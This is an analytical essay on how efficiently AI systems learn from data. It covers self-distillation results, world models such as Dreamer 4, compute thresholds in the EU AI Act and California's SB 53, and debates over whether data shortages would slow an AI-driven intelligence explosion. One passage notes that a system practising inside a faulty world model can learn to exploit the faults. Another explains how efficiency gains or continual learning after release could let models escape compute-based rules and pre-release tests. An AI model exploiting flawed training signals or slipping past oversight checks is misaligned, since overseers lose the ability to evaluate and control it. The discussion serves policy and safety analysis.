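If the example raises one token's probability from 5 to 40 per cent, the reward is +2.1, and if it lowers another's from 30 to 3 per cent, the reward is −2.3. Training makes the first token more likely and the second less likely, so the model learns to answer as if it had seen the example. Because the model learns from its own wording, its parameters need to change less than if it had to copy the expert's.

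In the best experiment, the researchers tested several ways of teaching new facts to a model with 7 billion parameters. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles it had never seen, all on natural disasters of 2025.

| Training method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction of the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating written answers to questions about the articles | 80% | 80% |
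| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but with the right article in view | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, which no single article answers. The gap between 9 and 89 per cent shows how much a model can fail to learn from a small amount of text when it only predicts the next token. But part of the gap comes from the questions, since a model trained to imitate written answers already reached 80 per cent.

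In another test, the model learned three skills one after another with self-distillation and kept the earlier ones, while with ordinary fine-tuning it lost them. Self-distillation also helped larger models more. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. If that continues, the method could help the largest models much more, though three sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

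Learning three skills and a few hundred pages is much less than what a person learns over years in a job. Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains and that the method takes about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The method also needs expert examples and a model that can already make good use of them. It did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, so it seems better at adding to a model's abilities than at changing how the model works.

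*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. When a program fails, the model receives the error message rather than only a score of zero. It recomputes its prediction for each token with the error message in view, and is trained on the difference between the new predictions and the original ones. This gave higher final accuracy from fewer attempts than strong versions of the usual method in scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming. The method makes better use of tasks that already have checkers, but doesn't provide checkers for tasks that lack them.

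Follow-up papers appeared within months, and many of them concern the method's weaknesses. In May, *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) cited a paper on the method with the phrase "isn't a silver bullet for continual learning" in its title. In September, *iSDFT* (2026) cited another on why self-distillation sometimes makes models reason worse. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), from October, addresses the same concern. Critics of a sudden gain expect new methods to develop this way, with a promising early version followed by a long public effort to fix it.

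### World models

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, as V-JEPA 2 does for robot arms. This approach could greatly reduce the data a system needs, because once it has learned how a world behaves, it can practise using its own predictions.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a system called Dreamer 4 that learned to predict the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside those predictions without playing the real game. It could then find diamonds in the game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It used about a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI system, which also learned from recordings but performed worse.

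But it found diamonds in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts. Small prediction errors build up over a long plan, and practice inside a faulty model can teach a system to exploit the faults. Minecraft also has fixed rules, while an office or a hospital contains people whose reactions are much harder to predict. A world model that was reliable in many fields would be a strong candidate for producing a sudden gain across them, but the published systems each cover one game or a narrow range of physical tasks.

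### Rules and tests triggered by training compute

Some AI rules use training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties to test it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

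A tenfold efficiency gain would let a developer build the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP, which is outside the Californian law. Ordinary progress has the same effect, but with efficiency tripling each year it takes about two years, which gives lawmakers time to respond, whereas a sudden gain would give them almost none. In Byrnes's scenario, training would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the EU threshold, and a small company would also be far below California's revenue limit. He therefore thinks knowing what the giant data centres are doing would help only slightly.

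Greenblatt's expectations pose less of a problem for these laws. If the first strong version needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be above both thresholds, and regulators would have some time to lower them before less compute-intensive versions spread. The European Commission can already place a model under the stricter duties on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, but it would have to know about the model first.

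Developers can set their own thresholds for testing in terms of effective compute. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, which it has since replaced, called for new tests when effective compute had grown fourfold or after six months of accumulated improvements. A tenfold efficiency gain would pass the fourfold threshold even if the developer used no more chips. But the developer has to measure the gain correctly, which is hard when its size varies by task.

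Testing a model's abilities directly avoids that problem, but continual learning would create another. A model that keeps learning after release may master something it failed in a pre-release test, as Byrnes points out. Developers would then have to repeat the tests during use, and copies of the model working for different customers might need separate tests.

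## Whether scarce data would hold back AI systems that do AI research

Finding a better learning method could take much less time if AI systems did the research. Each improvement would produce better AI researchers, so the next might come sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It focuses on an explosion driven by software alone, because developers can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years. A common objection is that AI systems learn from data, and faster research wouldn't speed up the supply of human writing or real-world experience.

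### When each step takes less time than the last

Whether progress would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, each takes 26 per cent more time, so progress slows down.

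Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A shortage of data could slow it, though they think this varies a lot by field. An AI agent can quickly test a change to a training program, while research in biology may require slow and costly experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists synthetic data, simulation and self-play as possible ways around a shortage, and treats their effectiveness as an open question.

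### Three phases of progress

The most detailed reply to the objection is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its author divides future progress into three phases:

- Developers keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research.
- AI software improves very quickly inside data centres.
- AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy.

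The author thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase. Code is abundant, but little data shows how a good researcher decides which experiments are worth running. Some AI researchers share this worry. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that data came up in five of its interviews as a limit on what AI could contribute to research.

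The second phase begins when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The author suggests that the AI systems and researchers together might supply ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking and computing power each account for half of research progress, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten).

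The author doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back AI systems that do AI research. Better software lets AI systems reach the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. The quality and coverage of the data are more serious concerns.

### Data better than people can make

Developers have improved their data mostly by finding or collecting the best that people can produce. They filter out poor web pages, pay experts for demonstrations and build practice tasks from existing software. The best data they can easily get this way has been called the human-quality ceiling. An undergraduate's worked solution is below this ceiling, and a superintelligent system's would be above it.

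Above the ceiling, there is no better data to collect, so AI systems would have to make it. They could think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. They could also set problems that they can't yet solve but whose answers they can check. Human experts already do this when they build an environment for a task beyond their own ability. The author therefore expects data to keep improving, but each gain to take more effort. The slowdown may be small, because data in many fields is already close to the ceiling and software progress doesn't seem to have slowed in those fields.

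### Techniques nobody has written about

Today's models handle the Transformer well because they were trained on the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, the next model would have almost nothing to learn it from. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques it invented. This disadvantage has been called the "paradigm tax".

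Adding a write-up of the invention to the next model's training data would help only a little, since current models need to see an idea in many contexts before they can use it well. The developer would have to generate many varied examples or improve the model's ability to learn from a few. Both take time and computing power. AI would have some advantages over people, because thousands of copies could practise a new technique at the same time and share what they learned.

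In the author's illustration, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If the data problems made every step 50 per cent longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be much faster than the first. The author would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

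### Whether the handicap stays the same

This reasoning works only if the handicap is about equally large at every stage. If it grew from stage to stage, it could cancel the acceleration, though how much it would have to grow depends on r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a central estimate for r of 1.07, which is included in the table, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

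| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth in the handicap per doubling that would cancel the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 4% less | 5% |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 12% |
| 1.9 | 28% less | 39% |

In the author's illustration, the handicap could grow almost fourfold between the two steps before the acceleration disappeared. With the published estimates of r, a much smaller increase would end the acceleration.

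The handicap could plausibly grow. Human experts would still be able to write and check training data early in the second phase, but not later, so part of the handicap would appear only after progress had begun to accelerate. Checking could also get harder. A program can test in minutes whether new code runs faster, but the value of a research plan may not be clear for months. But the paradigm tax would disappear once a model could learn a technique from a short description. Getting close to the human-quality ceiling might also be slowing progress a little each year already, in which case progress would accelerate more than expected once AI had passed it.

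A more serious problem is that the estimates of r come from years when developers could still draw on better human data. Epoch AI thinks most software progress might be due to better data. If half of it was, measured on a logarithmic scale, and nothing replaced that source, an r of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and each doubling would take longer than the last. For the acceleration to continue, machine-made data has to keep producing improvements after the human supply is used up. Reinforcement learning suggests that it can in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are available, but there is much less evidence that it can for research judgement.

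### Whether a better learner would work everywhere

In the third phase, AI would have to learn jobs that played no part in its development. Forethought's author accepts that trained networks transfer poorly to new tasks; one trained on chess can't play Go, for example. But the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games, and the Transformer, invented for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. The author therefore expects AI researchers to use digital tasks to develop a learning method that needs little data, and expects it to work on other jobs too.

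The distinction is sound, but the examples don't show that a method's sample efficiency carries over. When Google researchers applied the Transformer to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than established image networks after training on 1.3 million images, and did better only when trained on far more. AlphaZero's games all had exact rules, clear results and unlimited practice, and a method developed under those conditions might need them.

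The other example is human learning, which evolved for life on the savannah and turned out to work for string theory. But the savannah was full of physical objects, other people and incomplete information, so human learning generalized from a messy world to a tidy subject, while AI would have to generalize from tidy subjects to a messy world.

In-context learning, one of the author's favoured routes, also blurs the distinction. A model picks up a skill from material in its input, which already takes far less data than training from scratch. But the learning procedure is stored in a trained network's parameters, so it could have the same trouble with unfamiliar tasks as any other trained network. The author acknowledges that this is an in-between case and thinks it might need changes to the network's architecture as big as the introduction of the Transformer.

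Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought's author proposes developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, for example developing it on coding and mathematics, then testing it on the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government computer systems. This would be a good way to reject methods that don't transfer, but it couldn't fully test how well a method works with customers, patients or machinery. Developers would still need some real trials, which the author also expects them to run.

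Reed also objects that better sample efficiency doesn't help where no relevant data exists. Some information, such as which product customers will prefer, doesn't exist until someone offers them a choice. An AI system might learn quickly from the results, but it would still have to wait for them.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, sets out both sides of the dispute. It gives self-driving cars as a counter-example to fast transfer. They have taken decades because safety concerns limit how quickly developers can experiment on real roads. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that AI will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

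A reader's reply to Forethought also questions the second phase. The reader suspects that software progress can't accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good research judgement in a changing field depends on learning from few examples. The author expects AI to reach parity before then by making up for this weakness with speed, numbers and constant testing, while people continue to do the work for which data is scarce. If the reader is right, sample efficiency has to improve before the explosion rather than as a result of it.

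### Four months of recordings

A Forethought author estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience in each job within four months. Four months of recording by 1,000 people is about 330 person-years, or roughly 700,000 hours at 40 hours a week. Paying people an extra $10 an hour to be recorded would cost about $6 billion across 900 occupations. That is a lot, but AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

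Whether 330 person-years of recordings is enough depends on how much experience the system needs to learn a job. If a person takes five years to become good at a job, the recordings contain 66 times that much experience. A system that needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person would require 5,000 person-years, about 15 times what the recordings contain.

The recordings would also cover 1,000 separate four-month periods. They would include about 33 examples of something that happens to a worker once every ten years, but no example of one person following a two-year project from start to finish. An accountant's recordings might miss the end of the tax year. The recordings would show what people did, but often not why they did it or how it turned out.

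Reed told the news site that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, the first attempt to train on the recordings would probably fail. He expects many such delays to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, warned that rushing this kind of work produces "slop".

Companies may also refuse to share data that makes them competitive. Forethought's author thinks AI developers could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a model that only that company may use. An exclusive model protects the company's advantage, but AI learns more slowly because the data isn't pooled. Offering to buy the data can fail even when every company could gain by selling. For example, three companies might earn $1 each, and their combined profits might rise to $9 if all three sold their data but only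 to $5 if two did. A company that held out might take $4 of the $5, more than the $3 it would get from an equal split of the $9. The author still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

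return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They set the first at 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

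Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is probably too high. They spread the gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is too weak at present, though it seems to be strengthening.

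The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 per year. The table shows how the threshold changes with these estimates if research effort still grows threefold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
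| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At ten times a year, the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough. That figure is an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19 per cent a point.

Tadepalli finds the same sensitivity. An explosion happens in 49 per cent of the study's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined. The model leaves out limits on the compute needed for training and experiments.

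Data could also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose each round of improvement takes 14 days of work on methods and 14 days of gathering data. If AI did the methods work ten times faster, the round would shrink from 28 days to 15.4, and no further speed-up in methods could bring it below 14. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. They think better filtering of web text gives a one-time boost, while AI may help produce a continuing supply of data for post-training.

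An early experiment suggests that AI systems doing AI research can run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents look for ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, faster. The agents found some cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept making progress at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' result comes from only one run.

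Methods that work best at large scale are a further obstacle, because a software-driven explosion would have to happen with roughly fixed compute. Forethought's author suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion. The author counts this as a shortage of compute, but larger runs usually need more data too.

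Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100. But they point out that developers may have found so many large-scale methods because they expected their compute to keep growing. AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.
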